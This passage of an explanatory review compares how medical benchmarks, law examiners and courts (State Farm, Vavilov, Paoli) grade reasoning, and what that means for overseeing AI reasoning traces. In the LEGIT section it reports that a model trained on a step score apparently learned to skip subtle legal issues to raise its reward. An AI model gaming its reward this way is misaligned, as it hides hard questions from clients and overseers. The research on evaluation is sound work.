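Liam McCoy, one of the authors of the Science paper, led a separate study that reached a much less flattering result. McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 script concordance questions from ten datasets in several countries and medical specialties. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

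| Model | Average credit |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models that reason at length matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They also chose the ends of the scale too often, treating a new fact as if it made a diagnosis nearly certain or nearly impossible. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview scored 58.5%, below GPT-4o's 63.6%. This surprised the researchers because o1-preview usually did better on medical tests. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores, but it did not always lower them, since o3 came first.

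### How much of the gap could come from the scoring rule?

Script concordance scoring often gives less credit to extreme answers, so some of the shortfall may reflect how the models used the scale. In the earlier example of the normal CT scan, a model that answers −2 instead of the panel's most common answer, −1, earns 0.56, even though nearly all the panellists chose the same direction. If o1-preview had gone one step too far in this way on 22% of the questions, moving those answers one step back would have added 0.22 × 0.44, or 9.7 points, and brought its score level with o3's.

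The effect can be large in either direction. On the test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed, softening every extreme answer would have raised candidates' scores by more than the roughly 16 points that separate the best and worst models in the table. On the more balanced Australian exams, it would have lowered their scores. So the rule could account for much of the gap or none of it, depending on how often McCoy's panels chose −2 or +2.

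A simple check would be to merge −2 with −1 and +2 with +1, rescore the models and doctors on direction alone, and see how far apart they still are. Nobody seems to have published that calculation.

Adjusting for extreme answers would probably not account for all of the models' errors. McCoy and colleagues also found that the models failed to identify when new information should leave a diagnosis unchanged. If most of the panel answers 0, a model that answers −1 or +1 has treated an irrelevant fact as evidence, and the adjustment would not correct that error.

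*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's need for care, offers some independent evidence of overconfidence. On 217 ambiguous cases, every model's answers were more concentrated than the physicians'. But the physicians agreed with one another on these cases hardly more than by chance (0.041 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and one model's answers will naturally vary less than those of a group of people.

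o1-preview looked more accurate than doctors when asked for probabilities instead of points on a scale. The earlier version of the Science paper compares o1-preview's estimates of the chance of disease, before and after a test result, with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges that experts drew from the medical literature. After a positive test for poor blood supply to the heart, the reference range was 2–11%, the model's median estimate was 10.9%, and the clinicians' was 70%. Across the four cases in the paper's table, the model had the smaller average error on 11 of 12 estimates. But it put the chance of a urinary infection after a positive test at 90%, when the reference range was 0–8.3%.

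These results complicate using a doctors' panel as the answer key, because a model that reacts correctly to a positive test will lose credit if most of the panel overreacts. The results also suggest that the five-point format may cause some of the apparent overconfidence on script concordance questions, though four cases are too few to settle this.

### Right diagnosis, poor list of alternatives

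Rao and colleagues published another critical study in JAMA Network Open in April 2026. They gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, turning off web search and reasoning settings where possible, and medical students marked the answers. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the full information, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

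The failure rate of less than 10% for final diagnoses needs some caution. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) puts it at below 40%, which would be an odd way to describe a rate under 10%. The two figures may use different measures of success.

The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, combines five areas of clinical work, including the list of possible diagnoses, the choice of tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. It plots a model's accuracy in each area along one of five spokes, joins the points, and measures the area inside. If a perfect model scores 1, the formula for accuracies $r_1$ to $r_5$ is

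$$\text{score} = \frac{r_1r_2 + r_2r_3 + r_3r_4 + r_4r_5 + r_5r_1}{5}$$

Each accuracy appears in two of the products, so one weak area lowers the score more than it would lower an average. A model with an accuracy of 0.2 in one area and 1.0 in the other four would average 0.84 but score 0.68.

The best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored 78%, and the worst, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 64%. Under this formula, a model can't score 78% if its accuracy is below 0.45 in any area. So the lists of diagnoses must have earned a fair amount of partial credit, even though they "failed" more than 80% of the time. Presumably a list counted as a failure if it missed one expected diagnosis or added a doubtful one, even if most of it was sound.

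That would also explain why the emergency study's results look so different. Its graders gave full credit to a list of up to five diagnoses if the true one was anywhere on it, so a model could do well by naming the true condition and four poor alternatives. Rao's markers judged whether the list as a whole was appropriate, which is closer to what a supervising doctor wants to know. But Rao and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their result does not show that doctors would have produced better lists. It is also weak evidence about models with their reasoning settings on.

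### Checking the steps automatically

None of these scores grades each step of a reasoning trace, though MedThink-Bench comes closer. Experts list the reasoning points each question requires, and a model gets credit for the points its trace covers. The trace does not have to follow the experts' reasoning exactly, according to *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, which draws on the benchmark.

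A coverage score doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose the experts list five points for the man with a suspected clot in his lungs. One trace covers four and leaves out his recent surgery. Another covers four but wrongly says that a swollen calf makes a clot less likely. Both score 80% for coverage. The proposed rubric therefore gives separate marks for whether each step has support and whether the essential steps are present, and adds a flag for errors that endanger the patient. Nobody has yet tested whether markers who use it agree with each other.

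Researchers have also automated the marking of doctors' own notes. Schaye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, trained software to apply parts of Revised-IDEA to residents' admission notes at hospitals in New York and Cincinnati. They left out the summary and merged the two explanation scores into one, because the software had trouble distinguishing the explanation of the leading diagnosis from that of the alternatives. Human raters agreed well on the remaining scores, with intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.84.

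The software's score was how often it ranked a note that deserved a given mark above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new notes in New York, the best model scored 0.89 for recognizing a full-mark list of diagnoses, 0.87 for a list that deserved a mark of 0, and 0.85 for a full-mark explanation. It was much less reliable at identifying a middling list or a weak explanation, and the researchers stopped trying to score those directly. In Cincinnati, the score for full-mark explanations was only 0.75. These were small language models by current standards, so a newer one might do better.

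A much simpler program marked diagnosis lists best in Cincinnati. It picked out the names of diagnoses and any words that ranked them. Lists with fewer than two diagnoses earned 0, those with two diagnoses and ranking words earned 2, and all others earned 1. The program scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. This part of Revised-IDEA must depend largely on the form of the answer if counting names and ranking words gets that close to a clinician's mark.

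### Why the tests disagree

A language model can meet Revised-IDEA's formal requirements every time and can easily add text. Busy doctors often leave something out. In the newer set of New York notes, only 35% earned full marks for the list and 40% for the explanation. The residents who wrote them were writing for colleagues in a working hospital, while the models were told to justify their diagnoses. The comparison therefore overstates any difference in reasoning.

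The model only picks a number on a script concordance question, so a longer answer does not help. Even the panellists would rarely score 100%, because anyone who sometimes disagrees with the majority loses credit. A score of 67.8% therefore does not mean that o3 reasoned badly on a third of the questions. Similarly, o1-preview's 78 perfect scores do not mean that it reasoned correctly in all 78 responses.

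The script concordance test is more useful than Revised-IDEA for finding faults, because it can detect when a model treats an irrelevant fact as important. Revised-IDEA can show that a model has left out a reason, but current models seldom make that mistake.

### Newer models

The models in these studies are old. OpenAI has replaced both o1-preview and o3, and the newest models that Rao and colleagues tested date from 2025. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues went somewhat further in *Medmarks* (May 2026), running 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 30 medical tests. McCoy's public questions are one of the 30, but the headline results combine many tests and don't give a separate score for script concordance.

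The rankings again depended on the kind of test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the 19 tests with answers a program can check, but eighth of 12 on open-ended tasks marked by model judges, behind Baichuan M2, a much smaller model trained for medicine. Warner and colleagues also found that models usually wrote more on the questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. An overseer may therefore have reason to look more closely at a long reasoning trace.

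## How do courts and law examiners grade reasoning?

Law examiners and judges also have to grade reasoning without an answer key. Examiners mark students' answers to invented disputes. Judges read an official's written reasons for a decision and rule on whether the decision can stand. Before a trial, they also decide whether an expert's reasoning is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In each setting, the examiner or judge can disagree with the conclusion and still accept the reasoning. Courts have also had to explain which faults are serious enough to make an argument fail, and few of the medical rubrics do this.

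### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American law students learn to answer a problem in four parts, known as IRAC. The issue is the legal question the facts raise. The rule is the law that governs it. The application connects the facts to the rule, and the conclusion answers the question.

Suppose a bylaw bans "vehicles" from a park, and the police fine a woman for riding an electric scooter there. A student might write:

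> Is an electric scooter a "vehicle" under the bylaw? A vehicle is a machine that carries a person and has a motor. The scooter was carrying the rider, and it has an electric motor. It is therefore a vehicle, and the fine is valid.

An examiner might give 2 marks for the issue, 3 for the rule, 4 for the application and 1 for the conclusion. A student who wrote only "the fine is valid" would earn 1 mark out of 10. The form divides the reasoning into steps and gives the marker something to check at each one. This rule has two elements, a rider and a motor, so the application has to address both. A student who writes "the scooter is clearly a vehicle" has stated a conclusion without applying the rule.

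Bar examiners, who decide who may practise law, mark essays in much the same way. The Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states have used in recent years, includes six half-hour essays. Graders receive an analysis of each question that lists the points a good answer would cover and the share of the marks for each, which amounts to a weighted rubric. The exam's developer also advises graders to mark answers relative to one another, spreading them across the whole scale. One grader can then be more generous than another without much effect, as long as both would rank the answers alike. Relative marking works for an exam that has to compare candidates, but it is less useful for overseeing an AI, because the best of a hundred bad answers would still get a top mark.

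Bar exam graders practise on sample answers until their marks converge. In California, second graders reread the essays of candidates who narrowly fail, and the two marks are averaged. But bar authorities rarely publish how closely two graders agree on the same essay, let alone on how well it applies the law to the facts. Reliability figures for the whole exam don't show this either. Each essay counts for 5% of the total score and multiple-choice questions count for half, so the total can be stable even if graders often disagree about single essays.

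Critics of the form usually say that it makes legal reasoning look like simple deduction. The scooter answer gives no reason for its definition of a vehicle. Perhaps one court has held that a bicycle is not a vehicle and another that a moped is, so a lawyer would have to argue about which of the two a scooter more closely resembles. Perhaps a competing rule defines a vehicle by the danger it poses to pedestrians. If the council passed the bylaw to keep the park quiet, that would be a reason to let a silent scooter in. The student settled all these questions by choosing a definition, and the four-part form did not require the student to defend it.

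Some teachers prefer longer versions of the form, with a separate part that uses earlier cases to explain the rule. This makes the analogy to those cases explicit. But if the examiner's rubric lists one expected rule, a student who argues well for another may still lose marks.

### Four grounds for rejecting an agency's reasons

Judges review officials' decisions without a model answer, and those decisions aren't written in four parts. In the United States the leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to fit about 99% with automatic belts, most of which drivers could detach and leave off. The agency cancelled the whole requirement, saying that it could no longer predict a large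 increase in seatbelt use and that the likely benefit did not justify a cost of about $1 billion.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not justified this. Courts should not substitute their own judgment for an agency's, it explained, but the agency has to give a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A decision normally fails on any of four grounds:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
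2. It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

All nine justices found that the agency had ignored an important option, which was to require airbags. That was the obvious response if detachable belts did not work, and the agency itself considered airbags effective, but its statement did not discuss requiring them.

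The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. The agency distrusted the surveys because the cars in them would not start unless the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical. All nine justices deferred to the agency on that judgment. But the majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so people who wore belts only occasionally might wear them much more. The other four justices considered the agency's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model".

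Nine highly qualified markers, applying the same test to the same record, agreed completely about a missing step but split almost evenly over a weak one. This is a single case, but it makes sense that markers would find it easier to agree that a topic is absent than that its treatment is too thin.

Even a missing step can be hard to identify, because an agency can't discuss every possible alternative. The Court said agencies don't have to, but that this one had to address airbags because the existing rule already provided for them. *Responding to Alternatives*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, finds that courts still lack a consistent framework for deciding which alternatives an agency must address.

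The four grounds remain the standard test, and Pierce (2026) quotes them to describe what a reviewing court should do. Bolinder (2026) adds that a court must first decide for itself whether the law allowed the agency to act at all. On this view, judges give an agency no leeway on the step that establishes its legal power but considerable leeway on the step that chooses a policy. An overseer could likewise be strict about the steps in an AI's reasoning that state the law and more tolerant of those that weigh competing aims.

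The agency was free to cancel the requirement again if it gave a rational explanation. It could not rely on the reasons its lawyers thought of later, because under an earlier case, *Chenery*, courts judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

### Two kinds of flaw in Canadian law

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) explains in more detail what makes reasoning unacceptable. Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies living in Toronto under false names when he was born in 1994. Almost everyone born in Canada is a citizen, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. In 2014 an official decided that the exception covered Vavilov and cancelled his citizenship certificate. The Court found this unreasonable because his parents had never had diplomatic privileges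 and immunities.

The judges described two kinds of fundamental flaw. The first is incoherent reasoning, which may be circular, offer a false choice, generalize without support, or reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from the analysis. The second is reasoning that the law or the evidence cannot support, even if it is coherent. To find the second kind, a court looks at the statute that gives the official the power to decide, other relevant law, the principles for interpreting statutes, the evidence, the parties' arguments, the body's past decisions, and the effect on the person concerned. The judges added that these considerations are not a checklist.

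The person challenging the decision must also show that a flaw is central enough to make the whole decision unreasonable. The Court warned against a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error".

Suppose a housing agency sends this letter, with numbers added here to mark the steps:

> (1) The Act provides grants for adaptations that people need to reach their bedrooms safely. (2) Ms. Roy, aged 58, applied for a stairlift on 3 May. (3) Her doctor writes that she cannot climb stairs safely, but a physiotherapist watched her climb a full flight in March. (4) We prefer the physiotherapist's evidence because it comes from a test. (5) Anyone who can climb a flight of stairs once can do it safely every day. (6) In any case, these grants are for people over 65. (7) We refuse the application.

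The agency's file shows that Ms. Roy applied on 5 May and that she reported falling twice since the physiotherapist's test. The Act has no age limit. A judge following *Vavilov* might mark the letter like this:

| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The law | Acceptable | It describes the Act correctly. |
| 2. The application | Minor error | The date is wrong, but nothing depends on it. |
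| 3. The evidence | Acceptable | It summarizes both reports fairly. |
| 4. The choice between reports | Acceptable | Officials may decide which evidence to prefer. |
| 5. From one climb to every day | Serious flaw | This is a generalization without support, so the reasoning does not hold together. |
| 6. The age limit | Serious flaw | The Act contains no such limit, so the law cannot support it. |
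| 7. The refusal | Unsupported | It depends on steps 5 and 6. |
| Missing: the falls | Serious flaw | The agency did not respond to her main argument. |

Someone who marks the letter sentence by sentence can easily overlook the missing response, because no sentence contains the error and the marker has to know the file to notice it. The Court does not expect officials to answer every argument, but failing to address a central one suggests that they weren't paying attention to the case.

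The judge would cancel the refusal and normally send the application back. Even if a refusal might be justified, the judge could not uphold it by writing better reasons. The Court explained that doing so would relieve officials of their duty to justify decisions to the people affected.

### Upholding a decision the judge would not have made

Now suppose the agency reconsiders and refuses again. In its new letter, it corrects the date, omits the claims about daily climbing and age, and explains that both falls happened on an icy path outdoors, that Ms. Roy's indoor stairs have rails on both sides, and that she had no difficulty when the physiotherapist tested her three times in one day on similar stairs. A judge might still trust the doctor more and prefer to give Ms. Roy the stairlift. But under *Vavilov*, judges are not to ask what they would have decided or reweigh the evidence, so the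 judge should uphold the new refusal.

The day after *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court ruled on a dispute over workplace inspections. Canadian employers must inspect every part of a workplace at least once a year, and a postal workers' union argued that this included letter carriers' routes. An appeals officer decided that it covered only the depot. Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* describes how the Court upheld his decision because he had considered the law's wording, context and purpose, and the practical effects of his reading. He had not mentioned another relevant provision, but nobody had raised it, and it would have supported his conclusion anyway. The judges did not have to decide whether they would have read the law the same way.

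### Precedents that did not fit

In *Pepa v. Canada* (2025), a tribunal's reasons failed because it had relied on earlier cases without explaining why they applied. Pepa came to Canada in 2018 with a permanent resident visa, as her father's dependent child. She told border officials that she had recently married, which meant she no longer qualified. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025), her visa expired during the investigation, and a hearing nine days later led to an order to leave. The law lets foreign nationals appeal such an order if they "hold" a permanent resident visa. The tribunal decided that she no longer held one and so had no right to appeal.

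The tribunal supported this with a list of precedents. In *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies*, the administrative law scholar Paul Daly describes the faults the Supreme Court's majority found in them. One case, *Hundal*, interpreted an earlier version of the law, and several others were the tribunal's own decisions, which simply relied on *Hundal*. Another case concerned a visa that officials had revoked, whereas Pepa's had expired. The tribunal never explained why these differences did not matter, and it barely examined the wording or purpose of the current law. It also dismissed a precedent that favoured Pepa.

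The tribunal's reasons might have looked complete in the four-part form, because the tribunal identified the issue, gave a rule with citations, applied it to the date on the visa and reached a conclusion. The weak point was the analogy between the old cases and the new one. Critics say the four-part form tends to hide such analogies.

Seven of the nine judges found the decision unreasonable, but the two dissenters and two lower courts found it reasonable. The dissenters thought the change in the law didn't affect the point, and that the case about the revoked visa was really about whether a visa was valid. Judges can evidently disagree about whether a precedent is close enough to rely on, even when they apply the same test to the same page of reasons.

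### How much freedom do officials have?

The majority in *Pepa* declared that the only reasonable reading of the law was that a person must hold the visa on arrival, and told the tribunal to hear Ms Pepa's appeal. Justice Rowe agreed that the tribunal's reasons were inadequate but would have sent the question of interpretation back to it. He was concerned that the majority was engaging in "disguised correctness review", deciding the right answer for itself while claiming only to check the reasoning. The immigration minister had pointed out that many other provisions also refer to people who "hold" a visa, and Rowe thought the tribunal would understand the consequences for those provisions better than the Court.

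Daly thinks the majority's criticism of the precedents is fair, because a court can't defer to reasons that a tribunal never gave. But he agrees with Rowe about the remedy, which he calls "stark-naked correctness review". York University's *Reasonable Findings, Questionable Remedies* (2025) warns that uncertainty about when courts will take this extra step could make the system less predictable.

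This dispute began with *Vavilov* itself. Two of the nine judges, Abella and Karakatsanis, agreed with the result but argued that the new approach gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own and would revive an old habit of searching for errors. Daly disagreed at the time, arguing in Administrative Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* that the two groups of judges were not far apart, although he expected some judges to use the majority's stricter phrases to justify intrusive review. By 2025 he found it hard to ignore a pattern: when the Supreme Court finds an official's reading of the law unreasonable, it also finds that only one reading was possible.

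Grading how well an official dealt with the relevant considerations is difficult partly because someone must first decide which ones are relevant. Daly explains that Canadian courts decide this themselves, without deferring to the official. In one case, an information commissioner gave detailed reasons for ordering the release of letters in which Ontario's premier set out his ministers' priorities. The Supreme Court overturned the order because the commissioner had not properly considered the cabinet's interest in choosing when to announce its plans. In *Mason*, a tribunal's decision failed partly because the tribunal had ignored an obligation in international law that nobody had raised before it.

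Two overseers could likewise both apply *Vavilov* carefully to an AI's reasoning trace and give opposite verdicts, because one thinks the trace should have discussed something the other considers irrelevant.

### When one unreliable step excludes an expert

American courts come closest to grading individual steps when they screen expert witnesses. Under *Frye* (1923), courts asked whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test in federal courts and told trial judges to assess whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. Judges could consider factors such as whether anyone has tested the theory, its error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether it is generally accepted. They were to concentrate on the method and leave the conclusion to the jury.

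The next year, a federal appeals court drew a strict rule from this. In the Third Circuit's *In re Paoli RR Yard PCB Litigation* (1994), the plaintiffs said that PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, had escaped from a rail yard and made them ill. The court held that any step that makes an expert's analysis unreliable is enough to exclude the testimony, whether the expert chose a bad method or misapplied a good one. The judges doubted that anyone could separate the two, since a laboratory that consistently skips its quality checks could be said to be doing either.

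One of the experts in *Paoli*, a professor of pharmacology and medicine, had the plaintiffs tick their symptoms on a checklist, asked about their family history, and tested their blood and fat for PCBs. He did not examine them or read their medical records. The court upheld the exclusion of his testimony about their current illnesses because he had not done enough to rule out other causes. Another expert had examined only two of the 13 people about whom she gave opinions, and the court allowed her testimony about the current illnesses of just two plaintiffs. Residents in the New York study of admission notes also did worst at explaining the alternatives. They could lose at most 2 points out of 10 for this omission, while in *Paoli* the court could exclude the whole opinion.

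This resembles scoring a reasoning trace by its weakest step. If $r_i$ is the reliability of step $i$ and $\tau$ is the lowest level that counts as "good grounds", the *Paoli* rule is roughly

$$\text{admit the testimony only if } \min(r_1, \dots, r_n) \ge \tau$$

Courts don't score reasoning numerically, but if each step had to score at least 0.5, a judge would exclude the earlier trace A (0.95, 0.95, 0.40) and admit trace B (0.70, 0.70, 0.70).

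Taking the minimum over all steps treats every step as essential, so the wrong date in Ms. Roy's letter could invalidate an otherwise sound refusal. But under *Paoli*, courts exclude testimony only if the bad step makes the analysis unreliable, and under *Vavilov* they similarly excuse a minor misstep. To copy the courts, an overseer would first have to identify the steps that the conclusion depends on, then take the minimum over only those.

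The threshold also isn't very high. The court said that an expert's grounds must be good but need not be perfect, and that a judge can admit an opinion while believing it is wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that all three steps of trace B are correct is 0.34, so an argument can pass at every step and still probably contain a mistake. In court, the other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own, but an overseer who acts directly on a model's reasoning has no such second check.

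### From Joiner to the 2023 rule

*Paoli* left open how far a judge may look at an expert's conclusion. Under *Daubert*, judges were to look only at the method, but the Third Circuit thought the distinction between method and conclusion had little practical importance, because a judge who disagrees with an expert's conclusion usually believes there is a mistake at some step.

The Supreme Court took a similar view in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, argued that exposure to PCBs had contributed to his disease. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with very large doses. The trial judge excluded their testimony. The Eleventh Circuit reviewed the exclusion under a "particularly stringent" standard and reversed it, but the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's ruling. It held that method and conclusion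 are not entirely separate, and that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. In a reasoning trace, such a gap would be a failure at the step from evidence to conclusion, even if the evidence was sound.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now covers both points. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side that calls an expert has to show that it is more likely than not that:

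- the expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The committee that drafted the amendment was concerned that many courts were leaving doubts about an expert's data, and about how the expert applied the method, to the jury. The new wording makes clear that the judge has to resolve those doubts first. The side that calls the expert has to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable, but doesn't have to prove at this stage that the opinion is correct. A proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements to some machine-generated evidence.

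### Do judges apply the test consistently?

Beecher-Monas (2000) found that judges using the *Daubert* standard rejected evidence that scientists considered uncontroversial and that would easily have passed the test it replaced, while admitting evidence with no scientific basis. She proposed a five-step framework built on the criteria scientists use, because she thought judges could do much better if they understood a few principles common to all sciences. If she is right, a list of good criteria won't produce good marking unless the marker also knows the subject.

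The judges in *Paoli* disagreed about whether the expert who examined only two plaintiffs was qualified to testify. The trial judge ruled that she was not, citing her basic medical errors. The appeals court called her "arguably a relatively poor clinician" and accepted that she had made many mistakes, some seemingly significant for diagnosis. It still held that she qualified as an expert, because the standard for qualifications is liberal and many of the mistakes seemed minor.

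These disagreements have serious consequences, since a plaintiff whose expert is excluded may lose the case without a trial. This is largely what happened to Carol Heller, who blamed fumes from a new carpet for her respiratory illness. Judge Becker explained this in *Heller v. Shaw Industries*, where the Third Circuit reconsidered its *Paoli* rule. Because of this risk, *Paoli* had called for a "hard look" on appeal whenever excluding scientific evidence would decide the case.

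In *Joiner*, the Supreme Court rejected such closer scrutiny. Appeals courts now overturn a ruling on expert testimony only if the trial judge abused their discretion, so two judges can rule in opposite ways on the same testimony and both be upheld on appeal.

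## How well can a model's legal reasoning be graded step by step?

Several research groups have turned legal standards into criteria for grading AI models. Some take the criteria from a court's judgment and check whether the model dealt with the issues the court decided. Others ask lawyers to write a rubric for each question, or look for errors of law and fact in each step. An AI model usually does the grading, and it agrees with lawyers fairly well on total scores but less well on individual steps.

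### Turning a judgment into a tree of issues

The largest of these projects is LEGIT (Legal Issue Trees). In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert 24,406 civil and administrative judgments by Korean district courts into trees. The top of each tree holds what the plaintiff asked for and what the court ordered. Each branch holds an argument the parties made and the court's conclusion on it, with smaller issues below the larger ones that depend on them. The model under test receives the facts and the claim, predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning. For each issue, a grader decides whether the reasoning covers it and whether it reaches the court's conclusion.

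In one case, an insured person died with a rice cake in their mouth, and the beneficiaries claimed 54 million won. They had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. A paramedic had noted signs of choking, but the post-mortem left the cause undetermined, and a former husband testified that the deceased often drank and had fainted after drinking. The court dismissed the claim. Suppose a model predicts this correctly but never discusses whether the death was sudden and fortuitous:

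| Issue | Court's conclusion | Does the trace cover it? | Same conclusion? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | Claim dismissed | | Yes | 5 |
| 1. Must the insurer pay? | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 + 1 |
| 1.1. Was the death sudden and fortuitous? | Yes | No | | 0 |
| 1.2. Did the person choke, making the cause external? | Not sufficiently proved | Yes | Yes | 0.67 + 1 |

The score out of 10 is

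$$\text{score} = 5F + \frac{2C + 3K}{N}$$

where $F$ is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of issues below the top of the tree, $C$ is the number the trace covers, and $K$ is the number it covers and decides as the court did. Here the score is 5 + (4 + 6) / 3, or 8.33. (Lee and colleagues print 8.67 for this example, which does not match their formula.)

Given this case, OpenAI's o3 and a small Korean model, EXAONE 3.5, both wrongly predicted that the insurer would have to pay. They would get the same mark if only the final order were graded. But o3 raised all three issues and went wrong on the evidence of choking, which earns up to 3 points. EXAONE never broke down what counts as an insured accident, and scored 0.67. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 across all the test cases, though newer models would probably do better.

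### Agreement on totals and on single issues

Seven Korean lawyers, working in two separate groups, marked answers to 44 of the cases, which contained 300 issues. Lee and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. The two groups' agreement on the total score was 0.87. GPT and Gemini models used as judges had agreement with the lawyers of between 0.62 and 0.74, close to the usual minimum of 0.67.

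Half of the total score depends on one verdict about the final order, so these figures are weak evidence about single steps. The marker labels each issue as not covered, covered but wrong, or covered and right. With accuracy averaged over these three labels, agreement was 71% among the lawyers and 62% between Gemini 2.0 Flash and the lawyers. The model judge was more lenient and often accepted a concept that resembled the right one but was legally different.

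Marking issue by issue still worked better than asking for one overall mark. Agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.82 when they marked each issue, but only 0.26 when they gave each trace a single mark out of 10 with access to the whole judgment.

### Why training made a model raise fewer issues

Lee and colleagues then used the score as a reward to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B. For comparison, they gave the untrained model relevant laws and precedents, either found by a search program or cited by the court.

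| | Final order (of 5) | Coverage (of 2) | Correct issues (of 3) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| Untrained, with search results | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 |
| Untrained, with the court's citations | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |
| Trained on the score | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |

Before training, the model raised about 60% of the issues and decided 33% of them correctly. After training it raised 54% and decided 38% correctly.

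The formula never deducts points for raising an issue, so coverage is probably lower because getting a smaller issue wrong makes the model more likely to get the larger issues above it in the tree wrong. Among the larger issues GPT-4.1 addressed, it decided 92% correctly when it had got every smaller issue it raised right, 58% when it had raised no smaller issues, and 34% when it had raised some and got at least one wrong. In a case with seven issues, raising one more earns 0.29 points. If raising it and getting it wrong lowers the chance of a correct final order by more than about 6 percentage points, the model scores higher by leaving it out. Lee and colleagues think the trained model learned to stick to straightforward issues and avoid subtle ones.

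A client would want to hear about the subtle issues. In *State Farm*, all nine justices also faulted the agency for ignoring an important option. A developer training on a score like this could require a minimum level of coverage before giving any credit for correct conclusions.

Rewarding the steps helped the model predict the outcome. A model trained only on the final order predicted it less accurately than the model trained on the whole score, and reached a total of 4.31. Lee and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. The judge during training, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the lawyers at only 0.40. The scores in the table come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which agreed with them at 0.74, so the gain is unlikely to come only from the weaker judge's mistakes.

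### Step labels from official decisions

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MSLR, a Chinese dataset built from 1,389 official documents on insider trading. Legal experts divided each case into stages: how the inside information arose, when the person learned of it, what they traded, what they gained illegally, which law applied and what the penalty was. Annotators recorded about 43 labels per document, or 59,771 in all. Two annotators separately labelled more than 900 of the cases, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.83.

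A model's recall is the share of these labels that its reasoning reproduces. Dates and amounts must match exactly, while a program checks whether descriptions are similar enough in meaning. However, many of the labels record facts, and a sound legal analysis could easily leave out some of them, such as the trader's name, gender and year of birth.

Yu and colleagues also had a DeepSeek model grade each trace A, B or C for how complete and logical it was. These grades ranked the models differently from recall. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest grade score, 94.8 out of 100, but its recall was 65.8%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall, 72.5%, but a grade score of 69.7. Legal experts gave the same grade as the judge on 88% of 380 traces, which supports the grades, though a DeepSeek judge may favour a DeepSeek model. Yu and colleagues take the low recall as a sign that coherent-looking reasoning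 often departs from real legal reasoning. Missing background details could also explain some of the low recall.

### Looking for errors in each step

A marker can also look for mistakes instead of expected points. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, did this with 175 multiple-choice questions from a textbook on US civil procedure, supplying the relevant law with each question. They sorted faulty premises into three categories:

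- **Misinterpretation:** the model misreads, omits or misapplies part of the law or the situation.
- **Irrelevant premise:** the statement may be true, but the argument does not need it.
- **Factual hallucination:** the model invents a fact or contradicts the scenario.

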